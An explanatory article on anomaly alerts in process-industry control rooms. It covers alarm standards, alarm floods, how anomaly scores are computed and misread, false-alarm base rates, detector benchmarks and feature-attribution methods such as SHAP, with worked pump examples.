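# Explaining anomaly alerts to operators in safety-critical industry: written explanations, numeric scores and operator acceptance

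## Anomaly alerts in the control room

An anomaly alert is a message from monitoring software that data from industrial equipment no longer look normal. Power stations, refineries, chemical works and water companies run such software alongside older alarms, which typically sound when a measurement crosses a limit that an engineer set in advance. A well-designed alarm comes with a name for the problem and a procedure for dealing with it, while an anomaly alert often comes with a numeric score instead. Research on explaining these alerts examines how operators can use that score, and whether a few sentences of text, beside it or in its place, lead to better decisions.

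### The operator's task

The operator on shift monitors the plant, usually from a control room, and decides what to do when something looks wrong. The screens show schematic drawings of the plant with live readings next to each tank and pump, charts of how those readings have changed, and a list of alarms. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, built such a workplace for an experiment with 92 volunteers, using a simulated formaldehyde plant with three displays and eighty alarms. Each line of the alarm list showed the time, the plant section and a tag such as PAL01, where the letters stand for "pressure alarm, low". Each alarm had a written procedure with three stages: troubleshoot, take a control action, then check whether it worked.

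According to *Alarm Management* (2021), a webinar from the automation company ABB, operators until the 1970s worked with panels that displayed everything at once, and they could often recognise a fault by its pattern. Alarms took up panel space and engineering time, so somebody had to justify each one. Now an engineer can add an alarm with a click, at almost no cost, and the operator sees only the part of the process that is on the screen.

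A pump that circulates cooling water to keep a process from overheating might have four sensors, measuring bearing temperature, vibration, flow and motor current. If the bearing-temperature alarm sounds, the operator first has to notice it, which is hard when other alarms are going off. The operator then has to judge whether the alarm is real, because a broken sensor can also read hot. If vibration has risen too, a failing bearing is more likely. Next, the operator has to work out the cause, such as poor lubrication, a misaligned shaft or wear, and then estimate how long the pump will last and what will overheat if it stops. The operator can sensibly act only after these steps, for example by starting the standby pump, sending a colleague to look, or leaving the pump running and watching it.

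Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, by a former inspector at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, divides the operator's job into detecting the alarm, diagnosing its cause, working out a response and carrying it out correctly and in time. People may fail at any of these steps even if the hardware is perfect, so the inspector's first principle was that protection against a major hazard must not depend on a person answering an alarm. According to HSE's *Control systems* guidance, engineers typically assume that in a well designed system the operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training may reduce that to one in a hundred, but no lower.

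### What counts as an alarm

Two standards govern alarms in the process industries: the American ISA-18.2 and the international IEC 62682, whose current edition dates from 2022. Both define an alarm as a sound or visible signal that informs the operator of a malfunction, process deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". *Alarm Management*, by the safety consultancy exida, explains each part of this definition. The signal must be for the operator, so a message meant for a maintenance technician or a manager does not qualify. It must indicate a problem, which excludes routine events such as a pump stopping on schedule. The problem must also require the operator to act soon.

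British practice also relies on EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association that many regulators treat as good practice. Its third edition defined an alarm in nearly the same words but left out the response, as ABB's side-by-side comparison shows. The same guide does tell reviewers to make sure that all alarms have defined responses, so the difference matters less than it seems. According to PWE's *Good practice for all aspects of industrial alarm systems* (2024), a fourth edition came out in December 2024 with terms aligned with the standards. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the regulator HSE, also calls for a defined response to every alarm, and for limits that leave the operator enough time to carry it out before things get worse. Human Factors 101 concludes that a signal should not be an alarm if nobody can define a response to it.

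Plants apply these rules through a review called rationalisation. A team from several disciplines goes through the possible alarms, decides which to keep, and writes down the reason for each.

That review leaves a good deal of information about abnormal conditions that doesn't meet the criteria for an alarm, which the standards call an alert. The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2, as quoted in exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm*, applies the term to abnormal conditions that call for "assessment or action" without meeting the alarm criteria. In the IEC version, which appears in the OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*, part of a specification for exchanging industrial data, an alert concerns a condition that "can require evaluation when time allows". The American definition therefore allows for alerts that require action, while the international one suggests that an alert can wait. Neither definition helps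 much in practice. exida points out that ISA-18.2 defined the alert but gave no requirements or guidance on handling one; the committee later began a technical report to fill the gap.

### How many alarms one person can handle

EEMUA 191 recommends that an operator receive an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) explains that the rate is measured over ten minutes because an operator needs roughly that long to evaluate the situation, correct it and see the measurement start returning to normal before handling another alarm. The centre rates an average of about two alarms per ten minutes as sub-optimal and anything above that as poor. An alarm flood begins when the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes and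 ends when it drops below five.

Real plants have been a long way from this. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) set the guidance beside figures from industry that it credited to Matrikon:

| Alarms per ten minutes | EEMUA guidance | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Peak | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

The numbers are old and rough. The same source reports 2,000 alarms a day for power plants, which is about fourteen per ten minutes, not eight. But even the lower figures are several times the guide's limit, and the Energy Institute warns that at as few as ten alarms a minute, operators quickly stop using the alarm list and look for the fault some other way.

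The best-known alarm flood happened at the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales on 24 July 1994. A lightning strike upset the process, and for hours afterwards alarms came in at an estimated one every two or three seconds. Several operators missed that liquid was building up in a knock-out vessel, a drum that separates liquid from gas. The vessel overfilled and the plant exploded, causing damage that cost about £48 million to repair. According to Human Factors 101, which draws on the official HSE report of 1997, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes, or 25 a minute. Most of the refinery's 2,040 alarms had "high" priority although many were merely informative, so the few that mattered for safety did not stand out.

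Excessive alarms were only one cause of the explosion. The regulator's summary, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, also lists a control valve that was shut while the control system showed it open, screens that gave no overview of the process, plant modifications that nobody had assessed for their consequences, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. With a false valve reading and no overview, the two people at the panel would have had trouble finding the cause of the problem even at a tenth of the alarm rate.

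In August 2026 the automation supplier Emerson announced that its software had helped a Romanian refinery cut alarm volumes by more than 95% (*Emerson Helps Romanian Refinery Cut DCS Alarm Volumes by More Than 95%*, Automation World, 2026). The figure comes from the vendor, but a cut of that size is believable where most of the original alarms were a nuisance. Water utilities in Britain are at an earlier stage. *Ofwat-Funded Smart Alarm Project Hits Key Milestones* (Water Online, November 2026) describes a project that has finished its designs for an AI tool to sort and prioritise control-room alarms and is borrowing its alarm guidelines from oil and gas.

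Anomaly alerts add to this workload, because operators have to deal with them in the same ten minutes. Even a small rate of false alerts per machine adds up across a plant with hundreds of machines.

### From fixed limits to learned detectors

A conventional alarm uses a fixed limit. An engineer decides that a pump's bearing should never exceed, say, 90 °C, and the control system compares each reading with that figure. The rule is easy to understand and to pair with a response, but it uses only one signal and takes no account of operating conditions. A bearing temperature of 75 °C may be normal at full load on a hot afternoon and a sign of trouble at half load on a cold night, but neither reading would trigger an alarm set at 90 °C. Engineers can make limits vary with the state of the plant, but someone still has to work out each rule.

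A learned detector starts from recorded data instead. Engineers pick a period when they believe the equipment was healthy, and software uses that data to estimate how the signals normally move together. In most centrifugal pumps, for example, the motor draws less current as the flow falls, so a rise in current while flow falls is unusual even if both readings are well within their limits. The method needs no examples of faults, which helps in plants where serious faults are rare. However, it defines "normal" by the chosen period, so a healthy pump can look abnormal in an operating mode that period did not include.

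One common learned detector is the autoencoder, a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) that compresses a set of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the originals. For the pump, it might compress four readings into two numbers and then rebuild all four. Training adjusts the network until the rebuilt readings are close to the real ones throughout the healthy period. Two numbers cannot carry every possible combination of four readings, so the network comes to depend on regularities in normal data. When the pump's readings depart from those regularities, the network usually rebuilds them poorly, but some autoencoders rebuild abnormal data rather well and therefore miss the fault.

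The size of the miss gives the anomaly score, a number for how far the current data lie from what the detector learned as normal. With readings x₁ to x₄, each scaled by its usual spread, and rebuilt values x̂₁ to x̂₄, a simple score is the average squared error:

score = ¼ [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + (x₃ − x̂₃)² + (x₄ − x̂₄)²]

Many products then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The software raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Somebody has to choose that threshold, often by checking how high the scores rose while the equipment was running normally.

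A language model, the software behind chatbots, is another kind of learned system. It is trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, so it can write fluent sentences about whatever input it receives. In the systems discussed here, the detector usually monitors the pump, and the language model turns the detector's output, with or without other plant data, into a written explanation.

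### A score of 0.87

Suppose the cooling-water pump has a learned detector with its threshold at 0.80. At three in the morning, all four signals are inside their fixed limits and there are no new alarms on the alarm list. Then the message "Cooling-water pump, anomaly score 0.87" appears.

Under the standards, an anomaly score of 0.87 is hard to call an alarm because the rationalisation team can't specify a definite response to it. Being computed doesn't rule it out, since the IEC terms that the OPC Foundation reproduces include a "statistical alarm" and a "calculated alarm", which comes from a computed value instead of a direct measurement. For a low-flow alarm on the same pump, the team can write "check the discharge valve, then start the standby pump" and estimate how many minutes the operator has. But a score of 0.87 could come from a worn bearing, a half-closed valve, a drifting sensor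 or a way of running the pump that was missing from the training data. These causes need different responses, and one needs none. The time available might be ten minutes or three weeks. It is also unclear whether the alert should go to the operator or to a maintenance engineer.

A site could get round this with a catch-all instruction, such as "look at the pump display and call maintenance". HSE's principles allow alarms that call for timely "assessment or action", so the instruction might pass an audit, but the operator would still have to find the cause and guess the deadline. For an ordinary alarm, a team works out most of this once, in advance and with the plant drawings, whereas a single operator on the night shift has to work it out for every anomaly alert.

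## What an anomaly score tells an operator and what it leaves out

A score like the cooling-water pump's 0.87 can come from several kinds of calculation, so similar scores on a screen can mean quite different things.

### How a score is computed

The oldest established method adds up squared errors, as the autoencoder's score does. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) traces it to the early 1990s, when process engineers fitted a statistical model to data from normal operation and then tracked the squared prediction error. This is the same sum as in the autoencoder's score, but it isn't divided by the number of sensors.

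Suppose the pump's flow is below its rebuilt value by 1.6 times its usual spread, its motor current is above its rebuilt value by 1.2 times its usual spread, and the other two readings match their rebuilt values. The sum of the squares is 1.6² + 1.2² = 4.0.

A sum of 4.0 means little to anyone who doesn't know the pump, so engineers often compare it with the sums from the healthy period. If those averaged 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.75, then 4.0 is (4.0 − 1.0) / 0.75 = 4 standard deviations above the average. With four independent errors that each follow a bell curve, a healthy pump's sum gets that far above its average about once in 240 readings, or six times a day at one reading a minute. If the sum itself followed a bell curve, this would happen only about once in 30,000 readings, or once every three weeks. It doesn't follow one because a sum of squares can't fall below zero and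 has a long tail on the high side.

A percentile avoids the problem because it assumes no particular curve. It is the share of healthy readings that scored lower than the current one. If the pump's 0.87 were a percentile, 13% of healthy minutes would have scored higher, and a threshold of 0.80 would put a healthy pump in alert for nearly five hours a day. A threshold set by percentile needs to be more like 99.9%.

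The 0.87 could also come from plain rescaling, where the software divides the sum by a fixed ceiling and caps the result at 1. For the same pump condition, a sum of 4.0 becomes 0.87 with a ceiling of 4.6 but 0.50 with a ceiling of 8.

Even two detectors inside one product can disagree about what 0.87 means. Vautier, Caron and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Production*, describe TAMIS, a system that the French electricity producer EDF uses to check its day-ahead production forecasts. TAMIS reduces each forecast to twenty features, such as its maximum and its mean, and two detectors score every feature against three years of history. One of them computes

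score = 1 − (density of past values around the new one) × (their standard deviation)

If the past values follow a bell curve, a value at the average scores about 0.60. A value 1.5 standard deviations from the average scores 0.87, and roughly one day in seven is at least that unusual. The other detector uses only the extremes of the past values. It scores a value beyond anything in the history as 1 − r/2, where r is the old range divided by the range including the new value. To score 0.87 here, the new value has to make the range almost four times as wide.

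### Why 0.87 is not an 87% chance of a fault

None of these formulas gives the probability of a fault. To calculate it, an engineer would need to know how often the equipment fails, how often failing equipment reaches a given score, and how often healthy equipment reaches the same score. A detector trained only on healthy data can supply at most the last of these.

Labelled examples help TAMIS turn its two kinds of score into an estimated probability, using a further model that learns from days experts have marked as normal or abnormal. EDF's experts labelled 6,931 days and found 376 anomalies, but few plants could find that many labelled failures of one type of pump. Vautier and colleagues also warn that anomalies may be more or less common in their labelled data than in operation, in which case the estimated probability will be inaccurate.

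### What the operator still has to find out

The sum of squares doesn't show which sensors were abnormal. In the example above, low flow and high current gave 4.0. A vibration reading 2 spreads too high, with everything else normal, also gives 2² = 4.0. The first pattern suggests something rubbing or stuck inside the pump, and the second a worn bearing or a loose bolt. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, similarly object that learned detectors in industrial control systems (ICS) do not identify the manipulated sensor or actuator, which makes the root cause hard to diagnose. The usual remedy is feature attribution, which divides the score among the sensors.

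An operator who knows which sensor raised the anomaly score still can't tell from that alone what caused the anomaly, how urgent it is or how to respond. The score measures how far readings are from normal operation, which is a poor guide to how close the equipment is to damage. A loose temperature sensor may produce a very high score when there is no danger, while a bearing that will seize within days may score just above the alert threshold.

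A low score can also mislead. Blakely tested a detector that looks for sudden changes in each signal. When a simulated attack froze sensors at a false value, the detector ranked them as slightly less suspicious than healthy ones, because a frozen signal lacks the noise that a live one always carries. Detectors that compared each signal's level with its normal level easily caught the same attack.

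Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025), in *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, interviewed 18 practitioners who protect these systems and found that they often struggled with tasks beyond detection, especially diagnosing alarms. An earlier poster from the project, *Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024), divides alarm work into setting up the detection system, diagnosing and responding to alarms, and improving the alarm rules afterwards. AI research has concentrated on detection, and the researchers propose building tools for the other tasks too. The interviewees said plants rarely use AI detectors because they collect too little data, face regulatory obstacles and don't much trust vendors' products. Fung and colleagues suggest pilot projects in which practitioners can try out a model and see how it works.

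Although the paper's subtitle refers to the operators' perspective, the poster lists the interviewees as engineers, vendors, consultants and similar. Some of them may never have monitored alarms on a night shift. Still, they choose, install and maintain the alarm systems, and if they find diagnosis difficult with drawings and time to think, an operator working alone is unlikely to find it easier.

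### Two false alerts every ten minutes

Suppose a plant has 200 detectors, each checking one important machine once a minute, for a total of 200 × 1,440 = 288,000 checks a day. If each detector wrongly raises an alert in 0.1% of healthy minutes, the plant gets 288 false alerts a day, or two every ten minutes, even though that false-alarm rate looks excellent for a single pump. These false alerts alone are twice the load that EEMUA 191 recommends for all of an operator's alarms together.

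Now let one real fault occur each day, and let the detectors catch 90% of such faults, with one alert for each. The precision, the share of alerts that correspond to a real problem, is

precision = true alerts / (true alerts + false alerts) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 288) ≈ 0.3%

About one alert in 320 is real. Catching every fault would raise that share only from 0.31% to 0.35%. Most alerts are false because healthy minutes vastly outnumber faulty ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. To get one real alert for every false one, the plant would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 320,000 checks.

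The example is harsher than real life in one respect, because false alerts tend to come in runs, which software can group into single messages. Whatever makes a pump look odd at 03:00 usually makes it look odd at 03:01 too. If the false alerts came in groups of ten, the operator would face 29 interruptions a day, and the precision would be 3%.

Using fewer detectors helps more. Blakely calculates the false alarms from a single detector that watches a whole plant and makes a decision every 30 seconds. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises about three a day, and at 1%, about 29. If one real fault occurred each day and the detector caught 90% of them, its precision at the 0.1% rate would be around 24%. But the operator would then have to search the whole plant for the fault, which makes diagnosis even harder.

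### How people respond to false alarms

Investigating all 289 alerts would take an operator 48 hours of work a day, at the ten minutes per alarm that the IChemE Safety Centre allows. Some alerts will therefore go unanswered, and it matters which ones.

Frequent false alarms usually lead to what psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that false alarms lower people's trust in an alarm system, and they then react more slowly or stop reacting. The paper attributes the false alarms to a fail-safe approach to design, in which engineers try to miss as few critical events as possible by setting thresholds so low that the slightest deviation triggers an alarm. The operator then receives the alarms from all of these cautious thresholds.

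People seem to respond to alarms less often when fewer of the alarms are true. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) reports an experiment in which students worked on other tasks while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the participants matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, so they answered roughly half of the alarms when half were true. The rest answered all or none.

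Matching is an odd strategy when the alarms all look the same, because a person who answers half of them at random will miss half of the real ones. It is better to answer every alarm if a missed fault does far more harm than a needless check, and to answer none if the reverse is true. Bliss and colleagues tested nothing near a precision of 0.3%, so applying their results to the plant above is a guess. But an operator who matched at that level would answer one alert in 320 and respond to a real fault about once a year.

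Later findings are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites Wickens and Dixon, among others, as finding that drivers comply less with collision warnings that give more false alarms. But in its own second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low, and it lists simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally at different false-alarm rates. People clearly do learn to disregard bad alarms, but the proportionality of the 1995 result may not carry over from students at a desk to other tasks. None of this work involved operators who had run the same plant for ten years.

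For *How Industry Tackles Anomalies during Runtime*, Steidl, Dornauer and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people at 12 companies that monitor running systems, most of them in software. All 15 relied on rules that their companies had written themselves. Five also used a commercial AI monitoring product and complained about its false positives. Three of those five, all in finance, received its alerts by e-mail and had come to ignore them. Three people are a small sample, and they could probably ignore alerts safely, since a missed alert at a payment company is more likely to mean a slow website than a fire.

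"False alarm" covers two different situations. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* distinguishes false alarms, which signal an emergency when none exists, from nuisance alarms, which are annoying because they don't account for context, for example when small fluctuations or closely linked equipment set them off. Many anomaly alerts are nuisance alarms in this sense. If the crew runs the cooling-water pump at an unusual speed for a test, the readings are abnormal and the detector has worked correctly, but the operator already knows the reason.

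### Detection when the alarm rate is fixed

An engineer can always reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector will then miss more faults. A fair test therefore fixes the false-alarm rate first and then counts what the detector catches. Blakely did this for 11 detectors in October 2026, using data from a widely used chemical plant simulator and recordings from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely added the same kinds of artificial disturbance to both sets of data, mimicking cyberattacks that keep every reading within its normal limits, and allowed each detector a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

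The table gives the share of disturbed readings that the best detector in each family flagged. The classical family uses older statistical methods such as the squared prediction error, and the neural family consists of an autoencoder and a network that forecasts the next readings.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, simulator | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
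| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Sensors growing noisier | 100% | 100% | 79% | 0% |
| Linked signals shifted together | 100% | 100% | 41% | 2% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Small setpoint changes, as if by an operator | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Old readings replayed as live ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

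Based on simulator results, a buyer might reasonably have picked a neural detector to watch for sensor drift. On the real plant, the same kind of detector flagged a tenth of the drifting readings. An operator would still notice, because a reading came every 30 seconds. Flagging one in ten gives about a dozen alerts an hour, compared with three false alerts a day. If the detector flagged 1% or 2% of the drifting readings, there would be one or two alerts an hour, which are much easier to dismiss as noise.

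The comparison is somewhat unfair to the neural detectors. Blakely set their parameters once and never tuned them, and both plants ran at a steady state nearly all the time, which suits simple statistics. Blakely expects the ranking to reverse at plants that often start up, shut down or change products. The real and simulated plants also differ in many ways besides being real or simulated. The practical advice is still sound, though. A buyer can learn little about the detection rate at their own plant from a rate measured on a simulator.

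Blakely also tested an ordinary limit alarm. It raised no false alarms but caught essentially nothing at the severity used for the table, so going back to fixed limits would not solve the problem.

### What the numbers are good for

Anomaly scores are most useful for ranking alerts. If a system only applies a threshold, an alert scoring 0.81 looks as important as one scoring 0.99. When alerts are ranked by score, an operator can start at the top and stop when the alerts are no longer interesting.

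EDF's system scores every forecast and sends only the highest-ranked anomalies in a short daily e-mail. Before it was introduced, the main problem was the volume of alarms. Vautier and colleagues report that the ranking significantly reduced alert fatigue and let experts sort through cases faster, but they give no figures for either effect. The ranking doesn't deserve all the credit. They also say that the explicit features behind the scores were critical for adoption, because staff could read a physical cause from them.

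A public-health group at Carnegie Mellon University had a similar experience and did measure it. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes reviewers who faced tens of thousands of threshold alerts a day, abandoned them and went back to browsing charts by hand. On a quiet day they couldn't tell whether nothing had happened or somebody had set the threshold wrong. With ranked data and a new interface, they recorded events 54 times faster than by browsing and about five times faster than with a bare ranked list, which suggests that ranking alone made them roughly ten times faster. Only a handful of reviewers took part, and they tried the systems one after another, so some of the gain may come from practice.

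Both groups work at desks and can review the day's list in the morning. A control-room operator may have to decide during a night shift whether the pump can wait, and a ranked list always has a top item, even when everything on it is trivial. Ranking probably suits the maintenance engineer who plans next week's inspections better than it suits the operator.

A chart of past scores gives the operator some of the information about urgency that a single score lacks, although any reading of the trend is uncertain. A gradual rise from 0.30 to 0.87 over three weeks suggests wear, and there is likely to be time to arrange a repair. The same rise in two minutes suggests that something has broken or that somebody has changed something.

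Numbers are also easy to audit. If the plant stores every score, an engineer can work out after a failure which threshold would have caught it, how much earlier, and how many extra alerts that threshold would have caused over the year. Blakely's whole comparison depends on this kind of calculation, which is hard to do with a verbal label such as "high" unless the plant has kept the number behind it.

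Stored scores can also be compared with expert reviews to show how useful a score is. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) did this with the records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients. The software estimated how likely doctors were to make a given decision, such as not ordering a blood test, for a patient in that condition. The anomaly score was 1 minus that probability. The alert score was the lower of the anomaly scores on two consecutive days, so a decision had to stay unusual to rank highly. Fifteen doctors reviewed 222 alerts in groups of three, and an alert counted as useful if two of the three judged it useful.

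The share of useful alerts rose from 25% in the lowest band of scores to 66% in the band from 0.8 to 1.0, so an alert scored 0.87 had roughly a two-in-three chance of being useful, not an 87% chance. The scores sorted the alerts only loosely. In a randomly chosen pair of one useful and one useless alert, the useful one had the higher score 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some errors occurred because the software lacked relevant facts. For example, it recommended the blood thinner heparin for a patient who was back in surgery because of bleeding, which only the written progress notes mentioned.

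The hospital's figures come from a sample that favoured high scores, and pairs of reviewers agreed on only 59% to 80% of the alerts. Still, a doctor can act on a statement like "two out of three alerts like this one were useful". A plant that recorded the outcome of every alert could put the same kind of statement next to the pump's 0.87, but because real faults are so rare, it would probably have to pool several years of records from many similar pumps.

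## The evidence behind an alert: signals, expected values and past cases

An explanation of an anomaly alert has both content (the facts it gives about the plant) and format (the sentences, numbers or charts that present those facts). Any comparison of text with numbers has to separate the effects of the two. If operators do better with a paragraph that names the abnormal sensor than with a score alone, the sensor's name may have helped them, and a chart that named the sensor might have worked just as well.

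### Four kinds of evidence about the pump

Suppose the cooling-water pump's flow averages 200 cubic metres an hour with a usual spread of 10, and its motor current averages 50 amperes with a spread of 2. At three in the morning the readings are 190 and 54. The autoencoder rebuilds them as 206 and 51.6, so flow is 1.6 spreads below its rebuilt value and current is 1.2 spreads above. These two differences gave the sum of squares of 4.0.

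Signal contributions divide that sum among the sensors. Flow accounts for 64% of it, current for 36%, and bearing temperature and vibration for none. The operator can rank a worn bearing lower among the possible causes and start by checking whatever affects flow and current.

A chart of actual against expected values also shows the direction of each deviation and when it began. It would show flow at 190 when the detector's expected value was 206, and current above its expected value. If the deviations began when somebody moved a valve, the operator may need no further explanation.

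Similar past events come from a search of old alerts for the same pattern of errors. For example, the pump may have shown low flow and high current last March, when a fitter found debris in the impeller. Of the four kinds of evidence, only past events can provide a confirmed cause and repair, provided somebody recorded them.

Related alarms come from the alarm log. No new alarm accompanied the 0.87 score, but a search of the log might find a brief high-vibration alarm from the previous afternoon, when the pump started. An operator who came on shift at 10 p.m. may not know about it.

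### Dividing the score by error

The simplest feature attribution takes each signal's squared error as a share of the total:

share of signal j = (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)² / [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (x₄ − x̂₄)²]

Flow's share of the total squared error is 1.6² / 4.0 = 2.56 / 4.0 = 64%, and current's share is 1.2² / 4.0 = 1.44 / 4.0 = 36%. The software has already computed the errors, so calculating the shares takes little extra computation.

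An autoencoder's weakness is that it rebuilds every reading from all the readings, including the bad ones. Suppose the network has learned only that flow and current rise together, with 1.6 amperes more for every 6 cubic metres an hour. The pump is healthy and flow is 200, but a faulty meter shows a current of 56.7 amperes. The network rebuilds the readings as the nearest normal combination, 216 and 54.3. Flow again appears 1.6 spreads too low and current 1.2 spreads too high, so flow gets 64%. The operator would look for a flow problem when the fault is in the current meter, and the chart of expected values would support the mistake.

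### SHAP

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses an idea from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It measures how much the score rises when a signal's normal value gives way to its live value, and averages that rise over all combinations of the other signals. With d signals, the contribution of signal j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

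The sum runs over every group S of signals that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of signals in S. v(S) is the average score when the signals in S have their live values and all the others take values from normal records. The factorials give equal weight to every order in which the signals can be added.

The simple network above makes this easy to work through. Its score is (0.6 × current − 0.8 × flow)², with both signals measured in spreads from their averages. At three in the morning flow was at −1 and current at +2. If "normal" means that both signals are at their averages, there are four combinations:

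| Signals at their live values | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Flow only | 0.64 |
| Current only | 1.44 |
| Both | 4.00 |

Flow adds 0.64 if it comes first and 4.00 − 1.44 = 2.56 if it comes second, an average of 1.60. Current adds 1.44 if it comes first and 3.36 if it comes second, an average of 2.40. The contributions sum to 4.00, but SHAP attributes 60% to current and 40% to flow, so current is now the top signal. With the faulty current meter, SHAP correctly attributes the whole score to current.

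The two methods disagree because the error share depends on how far each reading is from its rebuilt value, while SHAP depends on how much each live reading raises the score above its normal level.

SHAP is much slower. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (2026) applies the same formula to suspicious prices with 19 features. An exact calculation would require 2¹⁹, or about 524,000, combinations per item, so the system estimates the result from 24 random orderings. In *Enabling Efficient and Flexible Interpretability of Data-driven Anomaly Detection in Industrial Processes* (2024), Zaccaria, Masiero and colleagues timed a general-purpose version of SHAP on a simulated chemical plant with 52 signals. One explanation took 62 seconds when the software used a tenth of the training data as its normal records, and almost 11 minutes with half. The longer time exceeds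 what alarm guidance allows an operator for one alarm. Their own method, which varies one signal at a time, took 3 seconds.

### Compared with which normal?

SHAP also depends on the choice of normal records, and three different choices give three different, arithmetically correct answers for this alert. The table above used a minute in which both signals were average. If the comparison is a normal minute with the same flow as the alert, 190, the normal current would be 47.3 amperes and SHAP would attribute the entire score to current. If it is a normal minute with the same current, 54 amperes, the normal flow would be 215 and SHAP would attribute the entire score to flow.

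*A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection* (2022) pairs each breakdown of how much the signals contributed to an alert with the normal example used for comparison. These examples come from the training data and are meant to cover every operating mode, since random sampling may miss a rare one. An operator who can see the example can at least object that it is a poor comparison, for instance because the pump was at half load when the alert was raised.

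More recent work tries to choose a fairer comparison automatically. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* that existing methods often rely on unrealistic changes to the signals and ignore the dependencies between them. In the pump example, SHAP scored a current of 54 amperes at average flow, a combination that a healthy pump doesn't produce. The paper's method instead explains an anomaly by comparing it with similar normal states. This should remove many impossible combinations, but the pump example shows that the explanation can still depend on which signals have to be similar.

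### How often attributions find the right signal

In a controlled test, researchers know which signal they tampered with, so they can check whether the attribution finds it. Fung and colleagues did this in their 2024 comparison of attribution methods, using 67 manipulations from two real water-system testbeds in Singapore and 89 from a simulated chemical plant. Earlier work had looked promising. One team located eight of ten attacks from a few high-error signals, but that dataset contained 32.

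The table shows how often the manipulated signal ranked high when the signals were in order of raw error at the moment of detection.

| Detector | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network | 39% | 57% | 68% |
| GRU neural network | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM neural network | 24% | 55% | 66% |
| PASAD (statistical) | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Autoregressive (statistical) | 8% | 23% | 35% |

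The two statistical detectors probably did worst because they model each signal separately. When a valve closes and the flow behind it falls, a detector that doesn't model the connection between the two flags both changes as anomalous.

SHAP did slightly worse than raw error at the moment of detection. In a plant with 100 signals, raw error would rank the true signal about 14th to 19th on average, and SHAP would rank it about 19th to 22nd. The comparison isn't quite fair to SHAP, because the researchers used it to explain only the signal with the largest error, not the whole score.

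Timing explains much of the failure. The neural detectors use the last 50 time steps as input. Just after an attack starts, most of that window is still normal, and long afterwards the rest of the plant has reacted. Attributions were usually best between 50 and 100 steps after the start, but the LSTM detected only 9 of its 113 attacks in that interval. When the window began exactly at the start of the attack, SHAP did as well as raw error, and LEMNA, a method from computer security, moved up to between 8th and 11th place. Nobody knows the starting time during a real incident, but an engineer reviewing stored data afterwards can try several possible times.

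The kind of signal mattered too. Raw error was much better at finding manipulated sensors than manipulated actuators, the valves and pumps that carry out commands. The other methods did well on actuators with a continuous range and badly on those that are either on or off. A weighted average of three methods beat each of them alone. It worked best 25 to 50 seconds after detection, and a control-room operator can usually wait that long.

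For slower processes, the wait may be hours. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) reports a simulation in which software attributed deviations to a fault, the weather or an attack. The software correctly identified 42% of attacks when the alarm sounded and 73% six hours later. Under the study's assumed costs, acting immediately on the most likely cause cost about twice as much as escalating every alarm, because the software had attributed most attacks to something harmless.

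### Why the biggest deviation may not be the cause

Even a perfect division of the anomaly score among the signals would not always lead to the fault, because automatic control can hide it. Suppose the pump's flow sensor starts to read 10% low, and a controller keeps the flow reading at 200. The controller opens a valve until the faulty sensor shows 200 again, which makes the real flow about 222. The motor then draws more current and the valve is further open than usual, while the flow reading looks normal. Any method that ranks signals by how far they have moved will therefore assign little or no of the score to the faulty sensor.

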